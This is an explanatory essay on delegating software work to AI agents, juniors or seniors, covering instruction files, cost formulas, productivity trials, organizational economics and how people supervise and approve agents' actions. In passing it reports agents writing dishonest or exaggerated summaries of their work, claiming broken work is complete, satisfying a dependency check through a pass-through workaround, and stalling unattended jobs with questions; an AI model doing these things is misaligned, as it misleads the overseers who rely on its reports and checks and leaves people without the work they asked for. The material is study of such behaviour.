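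Following instructions doesn't necessarily make an agent more successful. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four agents the same programming tasks with and without instruction files. On 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written such files, the files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. Model-written files lowered the success rate slightly, which could also be chance, and raised costs by more than 20%.

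The agents mostly followed the instruction files. When a file mentioned a tool for installing software, they used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which cost money without solving more problems. Overviews of the project didn't help them find the right files faster, probably because they could already find them by searching. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the instruction files to information the agent can't get from the project itself, such as unusual conventions.

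These results don't count against writing down the layer rule. A page that queries the database directly can pass every test, so a study that scores agents by tests won't measure the benefit of a file that prevents such queries. It is also unsettled whether these files make agents more expensive to run. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) compared agents on the same tasks with and without a file. According to Voria and colleagues, it found that the files were associated with 28.6% less running time and 16.6% fewer tokens, the pieces of text that models process. Both findings could be right, because a file that saves an agent some searching should make it cheaper to run, while one that requires extra checks should make it more expensive.

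Rules about structure may also make a task harder. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents' test pass rate fell by an average of 27 percentage points as the task added requirements such as layers and ways of accessing data. In another study it cites, a model wrote code that fit the intended design better when given an architecture document. A team that writes down the layer rule may therefore get code that fits the design better but works less often, at least on the first attempt. People probably also make more mistakes when they have more rules to satisfy, but the studies didn't compare people with agents.

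### Enforcing the rule instead

If the agent keeps breaking the layer rule, the company can have a program enforce it. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a system that turns the text of instruction files into automatic checks. In one of its examples, Microsoft's code editor VS Code, general-purpose utilities belong in the lowest layer, but agents focused on their immediate task put them elsewhere. The system maps which parts of the program depend on which others and reports any dependency that breaks the rule. When checking a rule requires understanding what the code is for, the system uses a model to judge.

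Such checks work equally well on people, and many teams had them long before agents. They apply to every page without depending on anyone's memory, but they enforce only what they can detect. Suppose the ticket company's check stops page code from using the database library. An agent could satisfy it by adding a function to the middle layer that accepts any query and passes it along unchanged. The page would again contain database queries, and nothing would ensure that it handled refunds properly. An engineer who knew why the rule existed would recognize this as the same mistake. The company could add a second check to catch it, but only after someone noticed the workaround.

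### Patel's objection

All of the methods so far depend on someone putting the lesson into words or building a check for it. Patel argued in June 2025 that, because of this, agents can't replace employees in most jobs, however clever they are. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to help produce his podcast, on short tasks with text as input and output, and rated them five out of ten. His human editors had also started out imperfect, but became extremely good by noticing many small things about what he and his audience liked. He thought people were useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice, and less because of their raw intelligence.

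Patel compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next student, who has never touched a saxophone either. No student will learn to play this way, however good the notes become. Patel thought there was an even chance that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any kind of office work. If AI didn't get better at learning on the job, he expected fewer than a quarter of office jobs to disappear.

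The comparison is unfair to the model in one respect, because each new student is a beginner and a new session of a good model isn't. The session is more like an experienced saxophonist joining an unfamiliar band, who could learn a lot from a page of notes about how the band plays. A model already knows what layers are and why programmers use them, so the ticket company only has to write down which convention applies. Patel partly allowed for this, since he expected written summaries to be most brittle outside software engineering, where less of the work is text. His argument is stronger when the lesson is about taste. A reviewer who rejects a design because colleagues will dread changing it may not be able to write a rule that identifies the next such design, but a junior who has sat through 20 of these reviews can often recognize it.

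Some AI researchers answered that the agents needed more context rather than a new way of learning. Hardly anyone gives a model all their old drafts, emails and review comments, but a model that had them might work out preferences nobody had written down. This seems plausible for a podcast or a small program. However, rereading that record for every task is expensive, and models tend to get less out of each additional page.

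Others thought that training could eventually work much like human practice. After each job, the system would adjust the model's weights slightly, based on the delegator's reaction or its own assessment of the result. On this view, models are worse than people only in degree, because they learn less from each example and are worse at telling whether they have done well. The second weakness is serious because an agent that learned from ratings as poor as those Kaddour and colleagues collected would pick up bad habits about as easily as good ones.

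A model that learns something new can also lose something it knew before, a long-known problem called catastrophic interference. The same weights serve many tasks, so an adjustment that teaches the ticket company's layer rule might change how the model writes code for everyone else. In a 2026 talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan presented tests of one possible remedy. If the model can tell from its context which task it is working on, training may be able to change the weights more selectively.

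Opinion is divided on how soon this will work. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel that the problem was important, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume. A start-up called Engram is trying to sell something of the kind. It wants to build a model that knows a company as well as an employee of several years does, but has not yet achieved this, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, an investor's interview with the founders. In May 2026, *What are the real problems of continual learning?* still considered humans better at continual learning.

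Patel still held this view in August 2026. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* repeats the saxophone comparison and says that AIs can't do whole jobs as well as people if they have to "just write Markdown files from session to session" (Markdown is a simple text format).

Events since 2025 only partly support Patel. Agents have become far better at freelance projects without learning on the job in his sense, so better models can make up for much of that lack when the brief contains what an outsider needs. But agents still fell short in Hong's trial on Epoch AI's own work, where more of the necessary knowledge is probably unwritten. Patel would expect this, although the agents' poor judgment could also explain it. For now, a delegator can expect to teach an agent conventions and procedures, but probably not anything the delegator can't describe.

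### One line reaches every copy

When a correction can be put into words, teaching an agent has some large advantages. If the ticket company runs 50 sessions a day, one new line in a shared instruction file reaches all of them by the next morning. Fifty engineers would each have to see the comment or make the mistake, and so would each new hire. The line also stays in the file when people leave.

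A file takes a few minutes to write, whereas the retailer's seniors gave up a substantial part of their own output to teach their colleagues. The teaching also depended on how easy it was to ask questions. When the offices closed, women on one-building teams received comments from 15% fewer people on each change, while the number for men stayed almost the same. A file is as easy to read at home as in the office. If models one day learn on the job, Patel points out, they could pool what every copy has learned, so one system would in effect be practicing every job at once.

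A bad correction spreads just as quickly. Suppose the reviewer adds a line to the shared instruction file saying that all database calls must go through the sales service, which is right for sales but wrong for customer accounts, where privacy rules are stricter. By the next evening, dozens of sessions could have moved account queries into the sales service. In a team of people, someone who works on accounts would probably have objected within hours. Deleting the line takes seconds, but finding and undoing the changes could take days, so the file should be reviewed like code.

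With an agent, unlike a junior, the delegator can also get an improvement without teaching anything, by switching to a newer model. A team troubled by Sonnet 4.6's dishonest work summaries might have spent weeks on better instructions, or it could have switched to Fable 5, which wrote far fewer of them.

### A new model under old instructions

But the new model may respond differently to everything the team wrote for the old one. In McMillan's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the "@tracked" comment to 68% of functions, Opus 4.6 to 55% and Opus 4.7 to 82%, all with the same instruction file. Opus 4.6 followed this rule less often than Sonnet 4.6, even though it was more expensive.

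Opus 4.7 also showed a new behavior: in 38 of 150 attempts, it replied with a question and wrote no code. That might be an improvement when someone is there to answer, but these sessions ran unattended, so the job stopped. The model may not be the only cause of the changes, because Opus 4.7 needed a newer version of Claude Code, which allowed it more reasoning by default. The distinction matters to researchers, but a delegator who updates both on the same day has to deal with the result either way.

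Old instructions can become harmful as well as ineffective. A line written to prevent one bad behavior, like each of Hashimoto's, stays in the file even if a new model doesn't have that behavior. Suppose the ticket company once told an overcautious agent never to stop and ask about small choices. A later model that is better at recognizing important choices might still obey that line and guess about refunds instead of asking. A human engineer would probably realize that advice from her first month no longer applied, or at least ask whether it did.

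A team can guard against this by keeping a dozen old tasks with known good results and running each one several times whenever the model or the surrounding program changes. It can also remove instructions to see which ones still matter. This takes some hours for each new release, and leading developers now put out several a year. Chan warns that models that keep learning after release would make the problem harder, because many testing methods assume the model stays the same. With such a model, the ticket company could test an agent on Monday and be using a slightly different one by Friday. Managers accept that people change too, but people usually change slowly, and a whole team doesn't change in the same way overnight.

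## Which tasks are worth giving to an agent, a junior or a senior?

Briefing a worker, checking the result and correcting it take time the delegator could have spent doing the task. An agent that writes code in ten minutes can still be a bad choice if reading the code takes all day. A junior can be a bad choice for the same reason, unless what she learns from the task is useful later.

### Adding up the cost

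To compare workers, it helps to convert everything into hours of the delegator's time:

C = B + V + f·R + q·L + W − G

B is the time spent briefing the worker, and V is the time spent checking the work. The work fails this check with probability f, and the delegator then spends R hours fixing it. An escaped error, a mistake that passes the check and later does harm L, has probability q. W is the worker's cost divided by the cost of an hour of the delegator's time. G is the value of what the worker learns, which reduces the total.

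Suppose the ticket company wants to let venues download their sales as a spreadsheet. The delegator could build this in 8 hours, with a 2% chance of an escaped error. These numbers and the ones in the table are invented.

| Term | Agent | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing, B | 0.75 hours | 1 hour | 0.25 hours |
| Checking, V | 1.5 hours | 1 hour | 0.25 hours |
| Chance of failing the check, f | 35% | 50% | 10% |
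| Rework, R | 2 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Chance of an escaped error, q | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Worker's cost, W | 0.1 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Value of learning, G | 0 | 3 hours | 0 |

The junior costs as much as the senior because she earns half as much and takes twice as long. The agent's work takes longest to check because its report doesn't reliably show where the mistakes are. The agent's G is zero because its next session starts from scratch, though adding a useful line to the instruction file would raise G slightly.

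A wrong figure in the spreadsheet would mean about 20 hours of apologizing to venues and fixing records, so the agent's total is

0.75 + 1.5 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 + 0.1 − 0 = 4.05 hours

Now suppose the task is to change how the company calculates its payments to venues. The delegator would still need 8 hours to do it, and the other numbers stay the same, but an escaped error would take 200 hours to deal with.

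| Who does the task | Spreadsheet (L = 20) | Payments (L = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 4.05 | 13.05 |
| Delegator | 8.4 | 12 |
| Junior | 8.8 | 16 |
| Senior | 9.0 | 12.6 |

Giving the agent the spreadsheet takes less than half as many hours as giving it to anyone else. The payments are no harder, but they take more hours with the agent than with the delegator or the senior. With these numbers, delegators should do the work themselves if an undetected error would mean more than 165 lost hours. People tend to give the agent easy tasks if they think of it as a junior and hard ones if they think of it as a senior, but in this example the size of the loss from an undetected error matters more than difficulty.

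The delegator could also give the payments task to the agent and check the work more carefully. If one more hour of checking halved the chance of an escaped error, the agent's total would fall from 13.05 hours to 9.05, which would again be the lowest. On the spreadsheet, the same extra hour of checking would save only half an hour. Whether an extra hour catches half the remaining errors depends on the task and the person checking.

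The agent's failure rate matters less when the delegator can repair the work. At two hours per repair, the agent would be the cheapest choice for the spreadsheet even if its first version always failed the check. If the delegator instead had to discard failed work and spend eight hours on the task, the agent would be worth using only if it failed less than about 63% of the time. That limit may be a problem for ordinary office work, where agents fell short in Hong's trial.

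### The delegator's attention

The delegator's own time on the task is B + V + f·R, which is 2.95 hours for the agent, 3 for the junior and 0.6 for the senior. The agent resembles a junior in this respect. A delegator who did nothing else in a 40-hour week could delegate about 13 such tasks to agents or juniors, or about 66 to seniors. Starting more agents wouldn't raise the limit of 13, because the delegator would already be busy all week.

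It may seem odd that anyone would give the spreadsheet to a senior, the most expensive choice in the table. But the table values an hour of the delegator's time at what the company pays for it, and a delegator with a long queue of important decisions may be worth much more than that. Suppose each hour of attention is worth λ times its cost, while wages and the harm from errors stay the same. On the spreadsheet, the senior is then cheaper than the agent when

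0.6λ + 8.4 < 2.95λ + 1.1

which means when λ is more than about 3.1. For the delegator to prefer the senior to doing the work alone, λ only has to exceed 1.08. A company short of money should therefore use the agent, while one whose best people are overwhelmed might do better to hire another senior, who can also supervise agents.

### Mollick's equation

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a simpler calculation in 2026, in One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*. He uses three quantities: the time the task would take you (T), the chance that the AI's output is good enough (p), and the time you need to request, wait for and evaluate an output (A). If you do the task yourself whenever the AI fails, you spend on average

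A + (1 − p) × T

hours, so delegating saves time when p is greater than A/T. If you instead keep asking until an attempt succeeds, you spend A/p hours on average, which gives the same threshold. That assumes each attempt has the same chance, however, and there were some business tasks that GPT-5.2, the model in Mollick's example, failed every time.

The example comes from GDPval, in which OpenAI compared AI models with experienced professionals. The professionals took seven hours per task on average, and checking the AI's work took an hour. Expert judges found GPT-5.2's work as good as the professionals' or better 72% of the time. Mollick calculates that someone who tried the AI first on every task would save three hours on average. Without any time for writing the prompt, the saving would be

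7 − 1 − 0.28 × 7 = 4.04 hours

so he must have allowed about an hour for the prompt. In the longer formula, his example has B = 1, V = 1, f = 0.28 and R = 7, with everything else zero.

The main omission in Mollick's calculation is escaped errors, because it assumes that after an hour of checking, the delegator always knows whether the work is good. If the AI's chance of an escaped error is three percentage points higher than the delegator's, as in the spreadsheet example, the three-hour saving disappears when an escaped error causes a loss of about 100 hours. The 72% is also only a rough estimate of p, because work can be worse than an expert's and still be good enough to use.

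One commenter raised a different objection, that explaining a task and evaluating the result often improves the delegator's own plan. That seems right, and it applies to people as well as to AI. The delegator should have spent some of the time counted in B and V thinking anyway.

### Token prices and wages

Mollick's equation also has no term for the price of the agent, but the omission usually matters little. According to Quality Digest, OpenAI reported that models could complete some GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. That figure excludes human oversight, repeated attempts and the work of fitting the result into a company's systems. A hundredth of eight hours is 0.08 hours, close to the 0.1 in the example. If the price of tokens rose tenfold, the agent's total for the spreadsheet would rise from 4.05 hours to 4.95, which is less than an extra hour of checking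 would add.

Agents are cheap enough that a delegator can ask for five versions and discard four. Asking the same of an engineer would be cruel and expensive. But someone still has to choose between the five versions, and reading them all could take more time than the agent saved.

Agents can be expensive to run. In Epoch's test of whether agents could match a research discovery, the agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. If an hour of the delegator's time costs $100, then $3,000 of computing makes W 30 hours, so the agent costs more than the people in the table.

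### What people hand over

Anthropic (2025), which makes an AI agent, provides the most detailed account of how engineers choose tasks for one. In August 2025, it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. The questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, grouped answers into bands of 20 percentage points, so this group may include people who could fully delegate nothing.

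Some respondents may also have taken "fully delegating" to mean not checking the work at all. By that definition, the task in the spreadsheet example can't be fully delegated to the agent, because checking the agent's work takes an hour and a half, but the agent is still the best choice for the task.

Most of the reasons the engineers gave for delegating a task correspond to a term in the formula. They liked to delegate work that was easy to check, which keeps V low. They chose self-contained pieces, which need less briefing, and throwaway code, where a mistake does little harm. One engineer didn't use Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes, presumably because the briefing alone could take that long. Another described a "cold start problem", where explaining how the team's code worked could take longer than doing the job.

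The formula doesn't account for boredom, even though people said that, on average, they wouldn't have enjoyed 44% of the work they did with Claude. One could correct for this by counting an hour of tedious work as more than an hour.

The engineers disagreed about whether to use Claude inside or outside their own expertise, and the formula explains why both can make sense. Someone who has never built a web page might need three days to build one, so an agent could save them a lot of time. But they will also take longer than an experienced developer to check the page, and will miss more of its faults. A security engineer called one of Claude's proposals "really smart in the dangerous way" and compared it to what "a very talented junior engineer might propose". Only a person with experience would have seen the danger. The chance that an error escapes therefore depends on the delegator as much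 as on the worker.

These answers are from the time of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and people now think agents can do more. About 9,700 Claude users responded to a survey that Anthropic (2026) began in April 2026. About 33% thought AI could handle 30 to 60% of their work tasks, 14% put the share at 60 to 90%, and 4% thought it could do their whole job. In total, about half thought AI could handle at least 30% of their tasks, so The Decoder's report on the survey, *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, overstates the result in its headline.

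The results aren't comparable with the 2025 study, because a task that AI "could handle" may still need checking, and people who already use Claude probably think better of it than others do. People early in their careers reported the largest share of tasks AI could do. This may be because companies give them well-specified tasks, which suit agents. They may also be less able to see what is wrong with an agent's work, in which case their estimates are too high.

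*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) looked at what people ask OpenAI's Codex to do. The researchers, who all worked for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, had a model read requests from a sample of individual users and estimate how long each would take an experienced person without AI. The share of users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The share with at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

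This is a large change in how much work people are willing to hand over at once, but it doesn't show how often the agent succeeded. Part of the increase may come from people using Codex more, since someone who sends 200 requests in a month is more likely to send at least one long one than someone who sends 20.

Longer requests are usually more likely to fail, because errors add up over many steps, as in the biology plans. Multiplying the steps' chances of success together gives an estimate for the whole request. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, considers even that estimate optimistic, because one error can cause others. But it also ignores that an agent can notice a mistake and fix it, so the true chance of success could be higher or lower.

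Users seem to expect some failures. In the Codex data, the first message in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour. Johnston and colleagues think people hand over the broad job first and then ask for narrower refinements. Managers work in roughly the same way with a capable but imperfect employee. This approach keeps R small because the agent does most of the repairs.

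People at different ranks delegated somewhat different work. In organizations outside OpenAI, writing code made up a particularly large share of use among early-career workers and contractors, while executives and managers used Codex more for documents. At most levels, though, the largest category was engineering operations. Junior engineers, who traditionally have nobody to delegate to, now have to brief an agent and check its work, often before anyone has taught them how.

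Few people outside OpenAI run a team of agents. About two thirds of Codex users, on individual and organizational accounts alike, never had two tasks running at once during the week studied. At OpenAI, where employees can use as much AI as they like, only 10.7% never did, and 28.6% had five or more tasks running at once at some point. OpenAI's employees also know the models unusually well, so other companies may not get the same results by copying how they work.

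### Measured time savings

People can choose their tasks carefully and still misjudge whether delegating saves time. In a METR trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial used tools from February to June 2025, so it is a poor guide to what agents do for developers now.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI. Ten of the developers had also been in the first trial. They now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include no effect.

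METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the developers and tasks that would benefit most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without, in case METR assigned them to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from joining. The argument that the study underestimated the savings is persuasive, but nobody knows how large the error is.

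In November, two METR researchers tried to avoid the problem by giving everyone AI and the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a model fine-tuning program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used one task with a clear score, the kind agents are best at. It shows that switching to a newer agent can nearly halve a person's hours on such a task, but it did not compare either agent with working without AI.

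Other methods give larger numbers that are harder to trust. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 records of agent sessions from seven METR staff. A model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, and the estimates implied that the staff were 1.5 to 13 times faster. The person with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at once on average. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain, partly because the staff used the agent only where they expected it to help.

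### Tasks that were never worth doing

Another reason for caution is that people choose different tasks when some start to take less effort. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in several ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

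METR (2026) explains the difference between speed and value with an engineer who has eight hours a day. Before AI, she writes four documents and four code changes, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a code change, so she writes four documents and eight code changes. Her old day's work would now take six hours, which makes her 33% more productive. But her new day's work would once have taken 12 hours, which makes her 50% more productive. If she chooses her tasks well, the increase in the value of her work lies somewhere between the two:

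gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

The gap between the gain on old tasks and the gain on new ones widens as AI helps more. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones. METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if it adds little value and a person does it only because AI has made it easy. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2025 that 27% of their work with Claude was work nobody would otherwise have done, such as building data dashboards. Some of that work must have been valuable, but probably not worth the hours it would have taken by hand.

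The formula at the start of this section compares ways of doing a task and assumes that the task is worth doing. Suppose the spreadsheet download is worth five hours to the ticket company. Building it takes 8.4 hours without the agent, which is too long to be worthwhile, but only 4.05 hours with the agent, so the company gains 0.95 hours. If the download is worth only three hours, the company loses about an hour by building it, even with the agent. In both cases, the delegator could truthfully report that the agent had saved 4.35 hours.

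The same problem affects measures of output. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code for Codex and had models estimate how long their accepted changes would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of their working days contained more than 24 hours of such work, up from 2% a year earlier, when the share represented only two of 101 days. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

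Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to convert output into value for Anthropic, whose staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before. In a standard economic model, if code output rises by a factor M and coding used to take a share β of a researcher's time, total output rises by

U = M^β

when nothing else gets faster. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate was a little lower, around 2.5, since agents may write longer code than people or speed up unimportant code the most, and others at METR disagree with him. Even so, an eightfold increase in one kind of delegated work becomes a much smaller increase in the whole, because the researcher still has to do the rest.

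### Knowledge hierarchies

The discussion so far covers one person delegating one task, but companies also have to decide who works for whom. The economist Luis Garicano gave the standard account in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). Knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, so it would be wasteful for everyone to learn to solve rare problems. Workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest to an expert, who spends all her time on problems they can't solve.

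Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour and can solve a share z of them. An expert spends h hours on each of the others. The number of workers she can support is

n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

If the workers can solve 80% of their problems and each question takes the expert 15 minutes, she can support 20 workers. If they learn to solve 90%, she can support 40. This is a fair description of a senior engineer with a team of juniors, and it shows why training the juniors is worthwhile.

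Garicano's workers know when they are stuck. As Kaddour and colleagues' results show, an agent often doesn't. If the expert can't rely on agents to bring her the right problems, she has to look at everything they do, and z drops out of the formula:

n = 1/h

She can now supervise only four agents, because checking each result takes her 15 minutes. The agents solve 80% of their problems, but she could still supervise only four if they solved 95%. She would gain more from an agent that flagged the 20% it got wrong, or from a test that let her check each result in six minutes and so supervise ten agents.

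Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs added AI to this kind of model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025). They distinguish autonomous AI, which can both do a worker's job and answer questions, from non-autonomous AI, which can only help a person do the job. A coding agent is closer to the first and a chatbot to the second.

In their model, non-autonomous AI benefits the least knowledgeable people most, because it gives them help they would otherwise need from an expert and can't take their jobs. Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, who get a large supply of cheap workers to supervise, while people with less knowledge have to compete with those workers. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, so limiting what agents may do by themselves would help some people but make the economy as a whole produce less.

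How autonomous AI affects people's jobs depends on how much it knows. If it knows about as much as a typical worker, people move from routine work to problems the AI can't solve. If it knows as much as an expert, more people do routine work and take their hard questions to the AI. So calling an agent a junior or a senior implies opposite predictions about what work its human colleagues will do.

These models measure knowledge on a single scale, which describes people better than agents. At the ticket company, an agent might find a database fault that the senior engineer couldn't find, then put the wrong year in its report on the fault. It would therefore make sense for the senior to take the problem to the agent and for a junior to check the report.

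## How closely must an agent be supervised, and who answers for its mistakes?

Managers leave senior engineers alone for days at a time, partly because seniors make fewer mistakes. An unsupervised senior could still spend the week on a pet project, or hide a bad decision until somebody else has to deal with it. Most don't, because they want a promotion or a good reference, and many would be ashamed of careless work. Managers can therefore monitor them less.

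### Working for a reputation

Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, worked out how concern for a career can make people work. In his model, employers pay a manager in advance each year, and no contract ties the pay to results. The manager's results depend on three things:

output = talent + effort + luck

Employers see only the output. If the manager worked for just one year, there would be no reason to make any effort. But nobody knows exactly how talented the manager is, so employers use each year's output to improve their estimate, and that estimate sets later wages:

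new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × (output − expected effort)

Here w is the weight employers give to the latest year. Extra effort raises output, which makes the manager look more talented. Employers know this and subtract the effort they expect, so it doesn't mislead them. The manager still has to make the effort, because anyone who did less than expected would look less talented than they are.

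The weight, w, shrinks as the record grows. If one year's output is as informative as everything employers knew at the start, w is 1/2 after the first year and 1/11 after the tenth. Effort therefore falls over a career, toward zero in the long run. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some mathematical errors in the model, but the results stayed qualitatively the same.

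This is a problem for the idea that reputation keeps seniors honest, because reputation should motivate juniors most. Holmström answers that the incentive lasts if talent keeps changing, because old results then go out of date. That is probably true in software, where an engineer who was excellent with one generation of tools has to prove it again with the next. Bonuses and professional pride also motivate seniors, but the model leaves them out. Juniors mostly need supervision because they don't yet know how to do the work, however hard they try.

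Concern for their reputation can also make people do their jobs worse. Holmström shows that a manager who dislikes risk may avoid a good investment because the manager would look untalented if it failed. The manager can claim there was nothing worth investing in. An engineer might talk a company out of a difficult migration for the same reason.

### What an agent has instead of a career

An agent doesn't work for a wage or promotion. It makes an effort because training rewarded effort, and it would presumably try just as hard on its last task before the company canceled its subscription. It also has no reputation to protect by avoiding hard tasks. But the delegator can't reward it for good work, and if training also rewarded work that only looked finished, fear of being caught won't stop the agent from producing it. Agents' exaggerated reports of their work suggest that this happens.

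The company that trained the model does have a reputation. If Claude deleted customers' files, Anthropic would lose customers, so it has a reason to train the model not to do that. This incentive works best on faults that many customers notice and can trace to the model. If the ticket company's agent leaves the refund code a little harder to maintain, Anthropic won't hear about it.

An agent's record is still useful evidence of what it can do. Switching to a new AI model is like a sudden change in a worker's talent in Holmström's theory, so results from the old model should count for less. A delegator who has relaxed supervision over several months should therefore check work more closely for a while after the switch, even if the new model is better on average.

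The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats an agent's autonomy as a design choice that developers can make separately from its capability. The ticket company could use the best model available and still make it ask before doing anything with payments.

### How much freedom developers give agents

Grove's rule was to supervise according to the task. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, half of whom used agents every day. The developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. The ratings depended much more on the developer than on the kind of activity. Testing got the most freedom, with 53% of developers choosing 4 or 5, and planning got the least, with 34%.

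Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in these ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. The other 70.3% includes measurement error and each developer's own pattern across activities. One developer might give agents freedom in testing and another in documentation, both for good reasons, and these choices would largely cancel out in the averages. Developers may therefore still consider the task, but they barely agree on which activities are safe to hand over. Two people on the same team could give agents very different freedom over the same code. Wu and colleagues suggest that teams decide on permissions together.

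A year earlier, experienced developers supervised agents closely. Between August and October 2025, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 of them work and surveyed 99 more for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. None of the 13 "vibed", which means trusting the agent's code without careful review. They gave the agent a median of 1.8 steps per prompt. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Nine developers working in their own field reviewed every change. Three working in unfamiliar areas didn't always read the code, but they watched what the agent decided and what the program did, and two of them refused to let it install software. No survey respondent thought agents were suitable for working completely on their own.

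That is roughly how a careful manager treats a junior employee. Developers may have relaxed their supervision since then, but the two samples are too different to be sure. Huang and colleagues studied only people with at least three years' professional experience, who may have reviewed code more carefully because two researchers were watching.

Wu and colleagues' survey shows that close supervision has become hard to keep up. Of the developers surveyed, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep pace with the code agents produce. Half sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 41% often saw agents report work as complete when parts were missing or broken. Agents reduced the workload for 83%, but 63% found at least half of the survey's ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The most demanding was reading code they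 hadn't written.

### Approval as a formality

Code review comes after the work. Many agents also ask for action approval, a person's permission to take a step such as running a command or reading a file. These steps can do harm that doesn't show up in the code. For example, the ticket company's agent might delete real sales records while cleaning up after a test, even if the code it submits has no errors.

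Developers who review their agents' code carefully don't always review the agents' actions as carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced, but 61% of them often let some type of action through without looking at it closely. The rate among the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't make up for it with more safeguards.

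These habits are self-reported, and approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it is sensible. It is less reassuring that developers of safety-critical systems approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how a superior's approval can become a formality even though she keeps the right to refuse. They call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over the decision real authority. In their model, a subordinate proposes a project, and the superior picks the project she prefers if she has learned enough to judge the proposal. Otherwise, she does best to accept it, since an uninformed choice of her own could be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, although the superior still has formal authority.

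Let E be the chance that the superior is informed, and α the chance that she and the subordinate prefer the same project. In the simplest version of the model, she overrules a proposal with probability

E × (1 − α)

An approval rate doesn't show whether the delegator or the agent is really in control. A delegator who refuses 3% of an agent's requests might be studying every request from an agent that is right 97% of the time. She would also refuse about 3% if the agent were wrong 30% of the time and she studied only one request in ten, approving the rest unread.

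Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). To test how closely people read these requests, the company had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and swap one request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Real users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so people do object when they have something substantial to read.

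Anthropic wanted to justify replacing these requests with "auto mode", in which a program called a classifier checks each action and allows or blocks it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and in August 2026 the company made auto mode the default on several of its plans. Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers may have been more careless than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Even so, a person doing real work would have to be several times more attentive than the testers were to match the classifier.

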